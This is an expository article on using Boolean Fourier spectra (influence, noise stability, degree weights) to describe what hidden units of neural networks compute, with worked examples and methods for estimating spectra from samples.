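# Boolean Fourier spectra as a measure of what a trained network represents

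## What is the Boolean Fourier spectrum of a hidden unit?

The Boolean Fourier spectrum of a function is a list of numbers that describes how the function's value depends on its binary inputs, singly and in combination. It comes from the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of theoretical computer science whose standard textbook is O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2014). When a neural network takes bits as input, its output and the value of each hidden unit are functions of those bits, so each has a spectrum. Researchers who want to know what a trained network represents usually look for patterns in its activations, the numbers its units produce. A unit's spectrum describes its activations exactly in terms of the input. It is harder to say whether the spectrum also measures what the network represents, partly because "represents" has several meanings.

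The mathematics is much older than this use of it. In 1923 Walsh introduced a family of functions that take only the values +1 and −1, to compare them with the sines and cosines of ordinary Fourier analysis. According to O'Donnell, Muller seems to have been the first to apply the resulting coefficients to Boolean functions, in 1954, while classifying functions of four bits. Theoretical computer scientists then largely lost interest until Kahn, Kalai and Linial revived the subject in 1988. Learning theory is one of the fields where it became established, and *Walsh Analysis in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) singles out two lines of work there: Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm, which learns a function by querying it at chosen inputs, and the work of Linial, Mansour and Nisan, who used the fact that constant-depth circuits have most of their spectrum on small sets of bits.

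### A hidden unit as a sum of parities

A hidden unit is a unit between a network's input and its output. It multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. After training, the weights are fixed, so the network's input completely determines the unit's activation. This holds in every layer, because a deeper unit is a longer composition of the same steps. If the input is a string of n bits, each written as +1 or −1, a hidden unit is therefore a function h that assigns a real number to each point of the Boolean cube, the set of all 2ⁿ such strings.

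The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is a simple example. Its activation is 1 when both bits are +1 and 0 on the other three inputs. If +1 means "true", the unit computes the logical AND of the two bits.

The building blocks of the spectrum are parities. For a set S of input positions, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S: it equals +1 when an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. In ±1 notation this is the XOR of those bits. The parity of the empty set is the constant 1. The central theorem states that every real-valued function on the cube has exactly one expansion of the form

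h(x) = Σ ĥ(S) χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets S. The numbers ĥ(S) are the Fourier coefficients, and the full list of them is the spectrum.

To see that an expansion always exists, start with the AND unit. The factor (1 + x₁)/2 equals 1 when x₁ = +1 and 0 when x₁ = −1, so the product of two such factors is the AND:

(1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 = ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂.

The same method works for any function h. For each string a, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 is a polynomial equal to 1 at a and 0 at every other string. Multiplying each of these polynomials by h(a) and adding them up over all a gives h. The final expression needs no squared bits, because xᵢ² = 1.

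Uniqueness comes from the fact that the parities are orthonormal under the uniform distribution, in which every string is equally likely. Multiply χ_S by χ_T. Any bit in both sets appears twice and cancels, leaving the parity of the bits that lie in exactly one of the two sets. If S and T differ, at least one bit survives. Each surviving bit averages to zero independently of the others, so the whole product averages to zero. If S = T, nothing survives and the average is 1. It follows that averaging h(x)·χ_S(x) over the cube wipes out every term of the expansion except one, which gives a formula for the coefficients:

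ĥ(S) = E[h(x) χ_S(x)].

Each coefficient measures how strongly the unit's activation correlates with one parity. Squaring the expansion and averaging over the inputs gives Parseval's identity, E[h²] = Σ ĥ(S)². For the AND unit, the four squared coefficients add up to 4 × 1/16 = ¼, which matches E[h²] because h² equals 1 on a quarter of the inputs.

Bun (2022), in *Basics of Boolean Fourier Analysis*, puts the functions χ_S into a single matrix, with a row for each string x, a column for each set S and χ_S(x) as the entry. The inverse of this matrix is its transpose divided by 2ⁿ. Going from activations to spectrum is therefore a change of coordinates that turns 2ⁿ activations into 2ⁿ coefficients. It loses no information, but it gives a simpler description only if most of the coefficients are small. With twenty inputs there are 1,048,576 coefficients, so for all but small networks researchers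 have to estimate the spectrum from a sample of inputs.

The coefficient on the empty set is the unit's mean activation. Coefficients on single bits give each bit's average effect, and those on larger sets describe interactions. *Spectral methods* (2026) interprets interactions as in experimental design, where an interaction effect measures how much changing one variable alters the effect of the others. This interpretation depends on the ±1 coding. With bits coded as 0 and 1, AND is the single product x₁x₂ and looks like pure interaction, but in the ±1 expansion above, two of its three non-constant terms are single bits. Both descriptions are correct, but only the ±1 products are orthonormal, which all the measures below rely on.

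Studies of modular arithmetic in networks use a related Fourier analysis. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses Fourier coordinates on the integers modulo a prime p. The basis functions there are waves over the numbers 0 to p − 1, while the basis functions for strings of bits are parities.

### Influence, noise and degree

A million coefficients are too many to read individually, so researchers summarize them with a few quantities. The simplest is the degree-k weight W^k, the sum of ĥ(S)² over all sets S with k members.

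The influence of bit i measures how much the function responds when that bit flips. For a function with values ±1 it is the probability, over a random input, that flipping the bit changes the value. The notion comes from voting. The geneticist Penrose proposed it in 1946 as the chance that one voter decides an election, and the lawyer Banzhaf, who rediscovered it in 1965, used it to sue a New York county whose weighted voting system gave some towns no influence at all. For a real-valued unit the definition is

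Infᵢ[h] = E[((h(x) − h(x with bit i flipped))/2)²].

Flipping bit i changes the sign of every parity that contains i and does not change the others, so the difference inside the brackets keeps only the terms with i in S. By Parseval's identity, the average is then the sum of ĥ(S)² over the sets S that contain i.

Total influence is the sum of the influences of all the bits. Each set S contributes ĥ(S)² to the influence of each of its |S| members, so the total is Σ |S| ĥ(S)², or equivalently Σ k·W^k. It is also called average sensitivity, because for a ±1-valued function it equals the average number of bits whose flipping would change the value. A function that copies one bit has total influence 1, a majority vote among n bits has roughly 0.8√n, and the parity of n bits has n, the maximum for a ±1-valued function.

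Noise stability concerns many small disturbances at once. Draw a random input x, then make a corrupted copy y by flipping each bit independently with probability δ. Write ρ = 1 − 2δ, which is the correlation between a bit and its copy. The noise stability of h at ρ is the average of h(x)h(y). For a parity of k bits this average is a product of k independent factors, each averaging ρ, so it equals ρᵏ. For a general function, as Bun (2022), in *Influence and Stability*, derives, the parities contribute separately:

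Stab_ρ[h] = Σ ρ^|S| ĥ(S)².

Weight on large sets fades fastest as the noise grows. For functions with values ±1, a more concrete version is noise sensitivity, the probability that h(x) and h(y) differ, which equals ½ − ½Stab_ρ[h]. With δ = 0.1, a function that copies one bit changes its value 10% of the time, a majority vote over very many bits about 20% of the time, and the parity of twenty bits 49% of the time.

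A spectrum has low-degree concentration if almost all its weight is on small sets. O'Donnell calls a spectrum ε-concentrated on degree up to k if the sets with more than k members have total weight at most ε. Several theorems show how these measures constrain one another, but each measure weights the same squared coefficients differently.

### Why divide by the variance?

Textbook results mostly concern functions with values ±1, whose squared Fourier coefficients always sum to 1. Hidden units have no such fixed scale. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network still computes the same function, but the unit's total influence becomes a hundred times larger. The size of the total influence is therefore no guide to what the unit represents.

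The remedy is to divide by the variance of the activation, which by Parseval's identity is the sum of ĥ(S)² over all non-empty sets S. The sum excludes the empty set because its coefficient is the mean, which the biases of the next layer can absorb. For example, AND with values 0 and 1 has variance 3/16 and total influence 1/4. With values ±1, it has variance 3/4 and total influence 1. Dividing the total influence by the variance gives 4/3 in both cases.

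Dividing a unit's total influence by its variance gives its mean degree, the average size of the nonempty sets in its spectrum, weighted by their squared coefficients. The mean degree is at least 1 for any unit that varies, and undefined for a dead unit, whose activation never changes. Low-degree concentration can be normalized in the same way by stating ε as a fraction of the variance. For noise stability, subtracting the squared mean and then dividing by the variance gives the correlation between the unit's activation on an input and on its corrupted copy. This correlation is the natural replacement for noise sensitivity in a real-valued unit, where the probability that the activation changes at all is not very informative because it includes even tiny changes.

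Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024), in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, apply mean degree, which they call Boolean mean dimension, to the output of whole networks. They evaluate it on random ±1 strings in place of the real data, whose full distribution is unknown. In their experiments, the mean degree peaks at about the model size where a network can first fit its training data exactly, which is also where the error on new data peaks. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, instead use the maximum degree, which is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. The maximum degree is convenient in proofs but fragile as a measurement on a trained unit, because a single tiny coefficient on a large set is enough to make it high.

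Fewer papers study the inside of the network. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) treats spiking neurons as compositions of Boolean functions and studies their noise sensitivity. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) takes networks trained on ±1 snapshots from quantum simulators, where each bit has a physical meaning, and expands a convolution over a small pattern of spins into products of those spins. Zhang and colleagues argue that the Boolean setting loses no generality, because a digital computer stores every variable as a string of bits. With that encoding, the theorem applies to any network. But the eleventh binary digit of a pixel's brightness means nothing by itself, and a parity is only readable if each of its bits does.

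### One unit worked in full

The unit h(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) has eight possible inputs, since each xᵢ is +1 or −1. Its activation is 3 when all three are +1, and 1 for each of the three inputs with exactly two +1s. The other four inputs have a negative sum, so their activation is 0. The mean activation is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/8 = 0.75.

For the coefficient on x₁, add up the activations again, this time giving each one the sign of x₁. The all-plus input contributes 3. Two of the inputs with activation 1 have x₁ = +1 and the third has x₁ = −1, so the sum is 3 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 4, and dividing by eight gives 0.5. The signs of x₁x₂ give 3 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 2, hence 0.25. For x₁x₂x₃ the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. By symmetry the other bits and pairs have the same coefficients, so

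h(x) = 0.75 + 0.5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 0.25(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃).

| Degree | Number of sets | Coefficient on each | Weight W^k | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | (mean, excluded) |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The weights sum to 1.5, which matches the mean squared activation, (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/8. Excluding the mean's weight, they sum to 0.9375, the variance. Each bit has influence 0.5² + 2 × 0.25² = 0.375, so the total influence is 1.125 and the mean degree is 1.125/0.9375 = 1.2. If a tenth of the bits are flipped on average, ρ is 0.8, and the correlation between the activation's new and original values is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768.

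The unit's activation is mostly a count of the +1s, with a mild interaction between bits, so the effect of one bit depends on the other two. Half the change in activation when x₁ goes from −1 to +1 is 0.5 + 0.25x₂ + 0.25x₃. That is 1 if the other two bits are both +1, 0.5 if they disagree, and 0 if they are both −1, because the ReLU then outputs 0 for either value of x₁.

The incoming weights alone do not determine the spectrum. If all three weights stay at 1 but the bias rises to +3, the sum never goes below zero, so the ReLU changes nothing and the mean degree is exactly 1. With a bias of −2, the unit becomes a three-way AND with a mean degree of 12/7, or about 1.71. If the bias is zero and the sign function replaces the ReLU, the unit computes the majority vote ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃, which has no degree-2 weight, a quarter of its variance at degree 3 and a mean degree of 1.5.

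### Three meanings of "represented"

Someone who says that a layer represents the XOR of two input bits may mean that the XOR is *decodable*, *salient* or *used*. It is decodable if a linear readout (a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant) recovers it. It is salient if it accounts for much of the variance of the activations. It is used if the network's output depends on it.

Two ReLU units are enough to pull these meanings apart. Let the layer consist of

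h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ½ − ½x₁ − ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂.

The readout h₁ + h₂ − 1 equals x₁x₂, the XOR, and the readout h₁ − h₂ equals x₁ + x₂. Both quantities can be decoded perfectly, but the single-bit terms are more salient, making up two thirds of the layer's variance, while the XOR makes up one third. If the network outputs h₁ + h₂ − 1, the single-bit terms cancel and it computes XOR. If it outputs h₁ − h₂ instead, it computes the sum and the XOR goes unused. The hidden units and their spectra are the same in both networks, which compute different functions because their outgoing weights differ.

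The usual test of decodability is a linear probe. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records one layer's activations, labels each input with some property, and fits a linear classifier or regression to predict the label from the activations. If it predicts well on inputs it was not fitted to, the property is decodable from that layer. Zhang and colleagues use a strict version of this idea to define a world model. They say a network has learned one if its representation equals the hidden variables behind the data, up to a simple transformation such as a linear map. Unlike a spectrum, which covers every parity for a single unit, a probe uses all the units of a layer together and tests a property the researcher chose beforehand.

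Salience can be far out of proportion to computational role in trained networks too. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a model in which an easy feature explains about ten times as much of the variance as a harder one with a similar role in the computation. Most of the individual units respond to the easy feature, and it tends to explain more of the activity even in units that encode the hard one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) attributes such gaps partly to the order in which a network learns its features, and partly to there being more ways to represent a more nonlinear feature. These gaps also affect spectra, because a squared coefficient is an amount of variance. Dividing by the unit's total variance corrects for the unit's scale but doesn't change the proportions within it. On its own, then, a spectral measure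 captures salience, and a separate argument is needed to relate it to decodability or use.

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can search a layer for properties without naming them in advance. An SAE is a small second network that learns to reconstruct the layer's activations from a dictionary of *latents*. There are usually many more latents than units in the layer, but only a few are active on any one input. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that limiting the number of active latents will make each latent respond to a single recognisable property. A latent's value depends only on the layer's activations, which in a network with binary inputs depend only on the input bits, so a latent is also a function on the Boolean cube and has its own Fourier expansion.

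## How is a unit's spectrum computed or estimated?

Computing a spectrum exactly requires running the network on every possible input, which is practical up to twenty or thirty bits. For longer inputs, the spectrum has to be estimated from a sample. A modest sample gives good estimates of individual coefficients, but influence, noise stability and the degree weights are all sums of squared coefficients, and adding up the squared estimates can give badly wrong totals.

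### Every coefficient at once

Each coefficient is an average over 2ⁿ inputs, and there are 2ⁿ coefficients. For twenty bits, computing them one by one takes about a trillion additions. The fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, which O'Donnell credits to Lechner in 1963, takes n·2ⁿ additions, or about 21 million, because the coefficients share most of their partial sums.

The method starts with a list of activations, one for each input string, and makes one pass over the list for each bit. In the pass for bit i, it pairs the entries whose strings differ only in that bit. If a is the entry with xᵢ = +1 and b the entry with xᵢ = −1, it replaces a with a + b and b with a − b. The sums are used to compute the coefficients on sets without bit i, and the differences are used for sets with bit i. After n passes, the entry for a given string is 2ⁿ times the coefficient on the set of positions where that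 string has −1.

For the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), the passes look like this:

| | +++ | ++− | +−+ | +−− | −++ | −+− | −−+ | −−− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the pass for x₃ | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the pass for x₂ | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the pass for x₁ | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Dividing the last row by eight gives 0.75 for the mean, 0.5 for each single bit, 0.25 for each pair and 0 for the triple, as before.

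Running the network is usually a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic. At thirty bits, the transform needs 32 billion additions, which a computer can manage, but its input requires a billion runs of the network. At forty bits, it requires a trillion. One set of runs serves every hidden unit, because each run computes all their activations. A faster transform would not reduce the number of runs. In November 2026, OpenAI published a proof in the proof-checking language Lean that the minimum number of operations for n bits, each a weighted sum of two numbers, is about √n·2ⁿ rather than n·2ⁿ. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, calculates that this could save a factor of four to five at most for a million values, in a model that ignores data movement and numerical precision.

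### Coefficients from random inputs

A coefficient is the average of h(x)χ_S(x), so we can estimate it by running the network on m random strings and averaging the same product over the sample. The strings have to come uniformly from the whole cube, not from the training set. If the unit's activation always lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the estimate misses the true value by more than ε at 2·exp(−mε²/2). For an error of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence, 4,239 inputs are enough, however many bits each input has.

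The same inputs can serve for many coefficients. The union bound says that the chance of at least one failure is no larger than the sum of the individual chances, even if the failures are related. On 100 bits there are 166,751 sets with at most three members. Requiring the sum of their failure probabilities to stay below 1% gives

m ≥ (2/0.05²) · ln(2 × 166,751/0.01) ≈ 13,859.

About 13,900 inputs are enough to estimate all 166,751 coefficients to within 0.05, only 3.3 times as many as a single coefficient requires. Using the same sample for many coefficients is the core of the low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan, which estimates all the coefficients up to some degree and uses the resulting polynomial to predict the function.

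The number of random inputs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of coefficients, so about 60,000 inputs are enough to estimate all 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients of a function on 100 bits to within 0.05. The data would be sufficient, but no computer could calculate 2¹⁰⁰ averages.

Hoeffding's bound assumes that activations stay between −1 and 1, which can make its guarantee too loose to be useful for units with a wider range. A ReLU unit that adds up 100 bits with weights of 1 can reach 100, although its standard deviation is only about 5.8. Dividing its activations by 100 to satisfy the assumption shrinks each single-bit coefficient from 0.5 to 0.005, a tenth of the guaranteed error. But the guarantee covers the worst case. With 13,859 inputs, the actual standard error on the original scale is about 0.06, small enough to detect a coefficient of 0.5. For real units, it makes sense to use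 Hoeffding's bound to choose the number of inputs and then report the observed standard errors.

*Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the low-degree algorithm that fits all the coefficients together by linear regression. Estimating each coefficient by a separate average treats the rest of the function as noise, whereas regression accounts for the other parities it includes. If the unit has no weight above degree 3, regression can recover it exactly. But ordinary regression needs at least as many inputs as coefficients, which here means 166,751 inputs instead of the 13,859 needed for separate averages.

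### Why squared estimates add up to too much

Squaring the estimated coefficients and adding them up overestimates the degree weights on average. Even when an estimate is right on average, its average square is the true square plus the estimate's variance. For a unit with values ±1, the variance is (1 − ĥ(S)²)/m, so each coefficient contributes up to 1/m of spurious weight. This is only about 0.00007 for the sample above, but there are 161,700 sets of size three. Their spurious weight totals more than 10, while the unit's true weight across all degrees is 1.

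Consider a unit that simply copies x₁. All its weight is at degree 1, yet on average the squared estimates from 13,859 inputs give the following:

| Degree | Number of sets | True weight | Average of the summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1.007 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0 | 11.7 |

The true weights of a ±1-valued unit can't add up to more than 1. In this calculation, every coefficient is accurate, but the total is still too large by a factor of thirteen. Because there are more large sets than small ones, sampling noise also looks like high-degree structure, and the simplest possible unit appears to have a mean degree of about 2.8. A researcher who took this at face value would wrongly conclude that the unit computes complicated interactions.

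Ignoring every estimate smaller than 0.05 removes the noise, but it can also remove real weight. For example, a majority vote among 101 bits has about a tenth of its weight at degree 3, spread over 166,650 coefficients of roughly 0.0008 each, all of which would be ignored.

A better remedy is to split the sample into independent halves, estimate each coefficient from each half, and multiply the two estimates instead of squaring one. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the product is correct on average. Individual products can be negative even though they estimate a squared quantity, but this is harmless when they are summed. For the unit that copies x₁, the degree-3 total is now estimated at 0, with a standard error of about 0.06.

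### Paired inputs

Influence and noise stability can be estimated without the Fourier coefficients, because both can be defined using pairs of inputs. The influence of bit i can be estimated by running the network on random strings with and without that bit flipped, then averaging the squared half-differences in the unit's output. Awasthi and colleagues define the sensitivity of real-valued ReLU networks this way, and they define noise sensitivity as the same average over pairs of a string and its noisy copy. The unit's mean cancels in the difference, so it doesn't have to be estimated separately.

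For a unit with values between −1 and 1, 1,981 random strings are enough to estimate the influences of all 100 bits to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. Each string needs 101 runs, one for the original and one for each flip, or about 200,000 runs in total. The total influence alone can be estimated with fewer runs by flipping one randomly chosen bit per string and multiplying the average by 100. With 13,859 pairs, this gives the copying unit's total influence as 1 with a standard error of about 0.08, whereas the summed squares would have given almost 37.

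Each sample for estimating noise stability is a string paired with its noisy copy. Again, 4,239 pairs give an error of at most 0.05, regardless of the number of bits.

Stability seems to offer a way to the degree weights as well. Grouped by degree, its formula is a polynomial in the correlation ρ,

Stab_ρ[h] = W⁰ + ρW¹ + ρ²W² + … + ρⁿWⁿ,

whose coefficients are the degree weights. Its slope at ρ = 0 is W¹, and its slope at ρ = 1 is the total influence. In principle one can measure the stability at n + 1 noise rates and solve n + 1 linear equations for the weights. In practice the equations are ill-conditioned, which means that small errors in the measurements become large errors in the solution. The reason is that the curves ρ², ρ³ and ρ⁴ look much alike between 0 and 1, and a mixture of two of them can closely imitate another mixture.

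Two spectra with no degree in common can have nearly equal stabilities. For example, suppose one has 5/9 of its weight at degree 2 and 4/9 at degree 4, while the other has 1/9 at degree 1 and 8/9 at degree 3. Their stabilities never differ by more than 0.007 for any ρ between 0 and 1, and at ρ = 0.5 both are exactly 1/6. Even at the noise rates where they differ most, Hoeffding's bound gives a sample size of nearly 900,000 pairs for telling them apart reliably.

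Noise rates above one half make ρ negative, which helps separate the two spectra in this case. At ρ = −1 every bit flips, so even-degree parities keep their sign, odd-degree parities reverse it, and the two spectra have stabilities of +1 and −1. But doubling all the degrees brings the problem back. Weights of 5/9 at degree 4 and 4/9 at degree 8 give nearly the same stability as weights of 1/9 at degree 2 and 8/9 at degree 6, for every ρ from −1 to 1. It seems safer to report the stability curve, and to estimate W¹, W² and perhaps W³ from split samples.

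### Searching for the large coefficients

None of these methods can find a single large coefficient on, say, seventeen of 100 bits. The degree weights might show that it exists but not which seventeen bits it involves, and there are too many candidates to check one by one. Goldreich and Levin solved this problem in 1989 for use in cryptography, and Kushilevitz and Mansour turned the solution into a learning algorithm in 1993.

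The algorithm searches for all sets whose coefficient has magnitude at least τ, a threshold that the researcher picks. It sorts the sets into buckets and discards whole buckets at a time:

1. Put all 2ⁿ sets into one bucket.
2. Split each bucket in two, according to whether the sets contain the next bit.
3. Estimate the weight of each new bucket, meaning the sum of its squared coefficients, and discard the bucket if the estimate is at most τ²/2.
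4. Repeat until every remaining bucket holds a single set.

A set with a coefficient of at least τ contributes at least τ² to the weight of every bucket that contains it, so the search never discards it if the estimates are accurate enough. For a unit with values between −1 and 1, the total weight is at most 1, so at most 4/τ² buckets survive at any time.

The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) illustrates the pruning. With τ = 0.4, the search discards buckets with a weight of 0.08 or less. The sets containing x₁ have a total weight of 0.375, so the search keeps that bucket. The sets containing both x₁ and x₂ have a total weight of only 0.0625, so it drops x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ without examining either. It returns the mean and the three single-bit coefficients.

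Sampling can estimate a bucket's weight, the sum of its squared coefficients, even when the bucket holds 2⁹⁰ sets. Suppose the search has processed the first k bits, and the bucket holds every set whose members among those bits are exactly S. For each sample, we fix the remaining n − k bits at random and draw two independent settings, y and y′, of the first k bits. We run the network on both strings and multiply the two activations together, then by χ_S(y)χ_S(y′). The average of this product over many samples estimates the bucket's weight. This works because averaging the activation times χ_S(y) over y leaves only the terms in the bucket, as a function of the fixed bits. The draw y′ gives a second, independent estimate of that function's value, so the product averages to the function's square. By Parseval's identity, the mean of that square over the fixed bits is the sum of the squared coefficients.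 As with the split samples, multiplying two independent estimates avoids the bias of squaring one.

These pairs have to agree on the last n − k bits. Random pairs almost never do when many bits remain, so the search needs chosen inputs. In Valiant's 1984 learning model, which Servedio (2025) surveys in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, the basic learner receives only random examples. Minzer (2021), in *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics Spring 2021*, says that letting the learner choose inputs makes it vastly stronger but less realistic. Choosing inputs is normal when studying a trained network, because anyone who has the weights can run the network on any string.

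The computation required grows only polynomially with n and 1/τ, but it can still be large. For 100 bits and τ = 0.1, the algorithm estimates up to 80,000 bucket weights, and each estimate needs about 5.3 million pairs of inputs to be accurate enough. Buckets at the same stage can share pairs, which reduces the total to about a billion runs of the network. Raising τ to 0.3 reduces it to about 11 million. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) cites a version whose running time grows only as n log n in the number of bits, though it still depends on τ.

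A researcher who suspects that a ±1-valued unit is a parity can check this with much less computation. Any parity satisfies h(x)h(y) = h(xy), where xy is the bit-by-bit product of two strings. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test, which Bun analyses, checks this equation on random pairs, running the unit three times per pair. If the equation holds for 95% of pairs, some Fourier coefficient is at least 0.9. Each bit in that coefficient's parity then has influence of at least 0.81, and every other bit has influence of at most 0.19, so the influences show which bits the parity uses.

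The bucket search works well only if a few coefficients hold most of the weight. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) relies on this assumption when it adapts the search to the units of a network layer. SPEX and ProxySPEX, which look for interactions between parts of a language model's prompt, rely on it too. The assumption fails for the majority vote among 101 bits, whose largest coefficients are about 0.08. A search with τ = 0.2 finds nothing, even though the function is just a count of votes.

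## What do influence, noise sensitivity and low-degree concentration tell us about a unit?

A few functions with known spectra show how far each measure can be trusted. Every function in this table takes values ±1, and noise sensitivity is given for δ = 0.1.

| Function | Total influence | Mean degree | Share of variance at degree 1 | Noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one bit | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10% |
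| AND of 10 bits | 0.02 | 5.0 | 1% | 0.13% |
| Majority of 15 bits | 3.14 | 3.14 | 66% | 18.8% |
| Parity of 3 bits | 3 | 3 | 0% | 24.4% |
| Parity of 15 bits | 15 | 15 | 0% | 48.2% |

The influence of a single bit is the easiest to interpret. If it is zero, flipping that bit never changes the unit's output. If it is high, flipping the bit often changes the output, but the influence doesn't show how. For example, x₁ has an influence of 1 both in a unit that copies x₁ and in one that computes a parity including x₁. The degree-1 coefficient on x₁ helps to distinguish these cases. For a ±1-valued unit, the absolute value of a bit's degree-1 coefficient equals its influence if raising the bit can only change the output in one direction. If the absolute value is smaller than the influence, raising the bit sometimes switches the unit on and sometimes off, depending on the other bits.

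Very different functions can have nearly the same total influence, which equals the mean degree of the spectrum. The parity of 3 bits has a total influence of 3, because flipping any of its bits always changes the value. The majority of 15 bits has a total influence of 3.14. On 39% of inputs it is one vote away from the opposite result, and flipping any of eight bits would change it, while on the other 61% no single flip would. A mean degree of about three is therefore not enough to show three-way interactions. All of the parity's weight is at degree 3, but only 12% of the majority's is. The degree-1 weight distinguishes the two functions, since it is 0 for the parity and about 0.66 for the majority.

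### Does low total influence mean few relevant bits?

If a ±1-valued unit has very many input bits, low total influence means that a function of relatively few of them can approximate it. A function that depends on only j of its bits is called a j-junta, and its total influence can't grow with the number of bits it ignores. *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models* (2017) describes Friedgut's junta theorem as a kind of converse. If a ±1-valued function has total influence at most K, then for any ε it agrees with some junta on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The junta needs at most 2^(cK/ε) bits, where c is a constant, and this bound doesn't depend on n, the total number of bits.

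The proof discards most of the spectrum in two steps. Total influence weights each squared coefficient by the size of its set, so sets with more than K/ε members can hold a total weight of at most ε. The second, harder step removes the smaller sets that contain a bit of very low influence. Flipping such a bit rarely changes the function, and hypercontractivity shows that a function that is rarely non-zero has little weight on small sets. The remaining sets contain only influential bits, and at most K/τ bits can have influence τ or more. *On the Analysis of Boolean Functions and Fourier-Entropy-Influence Conjecture* (2023) states the theorem in this spectral form, with all but 2ε of the weight on small sets of influential bits.

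The junta can be too large for the theorem to be useful. The version in *Edge-isoperimetric inequalities and influences* allows roughly K·exp(K/(2ε)) bits. With ε = 0.1, that is about 150 bits when K is 1 and about ten million when K is 3. For a unit with 100 inputs, both bounds exceed the number of inputs, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It is better to estimate the 100 influences and inspect them.

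*Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler* (Eldan, Kindler and colleagues, 2022) weakens the theorem's assumption from a bound on the average of s, the number of sensitive bits at an input, to a bound on the average of sᵖ, for some fixed p above ½ and at most 1. This gives less weight to the few inputs with many sensitive bits. Majority shows why p has to exceed ½. About 1.6/√n of its inputs have roughly n/2 sensitive bits and the rest have none, so the average of √s stays near 1.13 for any large n, yet majority is not close to any small junta.

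Two of the theorem's assumptions matter for hidden units. First, the function must take only two values. The real-valued function (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n has variance 1 and total influence 1, the lowest possible for that variance, but it depends equally on all n bits. A ReLU unit with zero bias and many similar weights behaves similarly. By the central limit theorem, about 73% of its variance is at degree 1 and its mean degree is about 1.47, whether it depends on a hundred bits or a million. So a low mean degree is not evidence that a ReLU unit depends on only a few bits.

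Second, the bits must be fair. *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (2026) gives a counterexample for biased bits. Suppose each bit is true with a small probability p, and take the OR of 1/p of them. This function is true about 63% of the time, and its total influence, rescaled for biased bits, stays bounded as p shrinks. But no junta of fixed size comes close to it. Inputs that record whether rare things are present have bits like these.

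### Noise sensitivity and high-degree weight

By the stability formula, the noise sensitivity of a ±1-valued unit is a weighted average, over its spectrum, of (1 − (1 − 2δ)ᵏ)/2, the probability that noise changes a parity of k bits. For sets with at least 1/δ members, this probability is at least (1 − e⁻²)/2, or about 0.43. Weight on such large sets therefore has to show up as noise sensitivity, which gives the bound

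weight on sets of 1/δ or more bits ≤ NS_δ/0.43 ≤ 3·NS_δ.

For example, if a unit changes its value 2% of the time when 1% of the bits flip, at most 6% of its weight is on sets of 100 or more bits. The same argument applies to a real-valued unit. If c is the correlation between its activations on an input and on a noisy copy of that input, at most 1.16 × (1 − c) of its variance is at degree 1/δ or above.

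This bound is not much use for short inputs. A unit that is +1 on exactly half of all inputs changes with probability at least δ, because every non-empty parity does. At δ = 0.1, the bound for such a unit is therefore at least 23%, even with the sharper constant. For twenty-bit inputs, it is easier to compute the whole spectrum.

There is also a bound in the other direction. If all but ε of a unit's weight is on sets of at most k bits, its noise sensitivity is at most kδ + ε/2. High noise sensitivity is therefore evidence of high-degree weight. For example, a unit whose output changes 30% of the time at δ = 0.01 must have at least 40% of its weight on sets of more than ten bits.

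A small amount of weight on large sets affects total influence more than it affects noise sensitivity. In the majority of 15 bits, sets of nine or more bits hold 13% of the weight but contribute half of the total influence. As the number of bits increases, the majority's total influence keeps growing, while its noise sensitivity levels off. If two units differ in total influence but have similar stability curves, the difference may come from a small amount of weight on very large sets.

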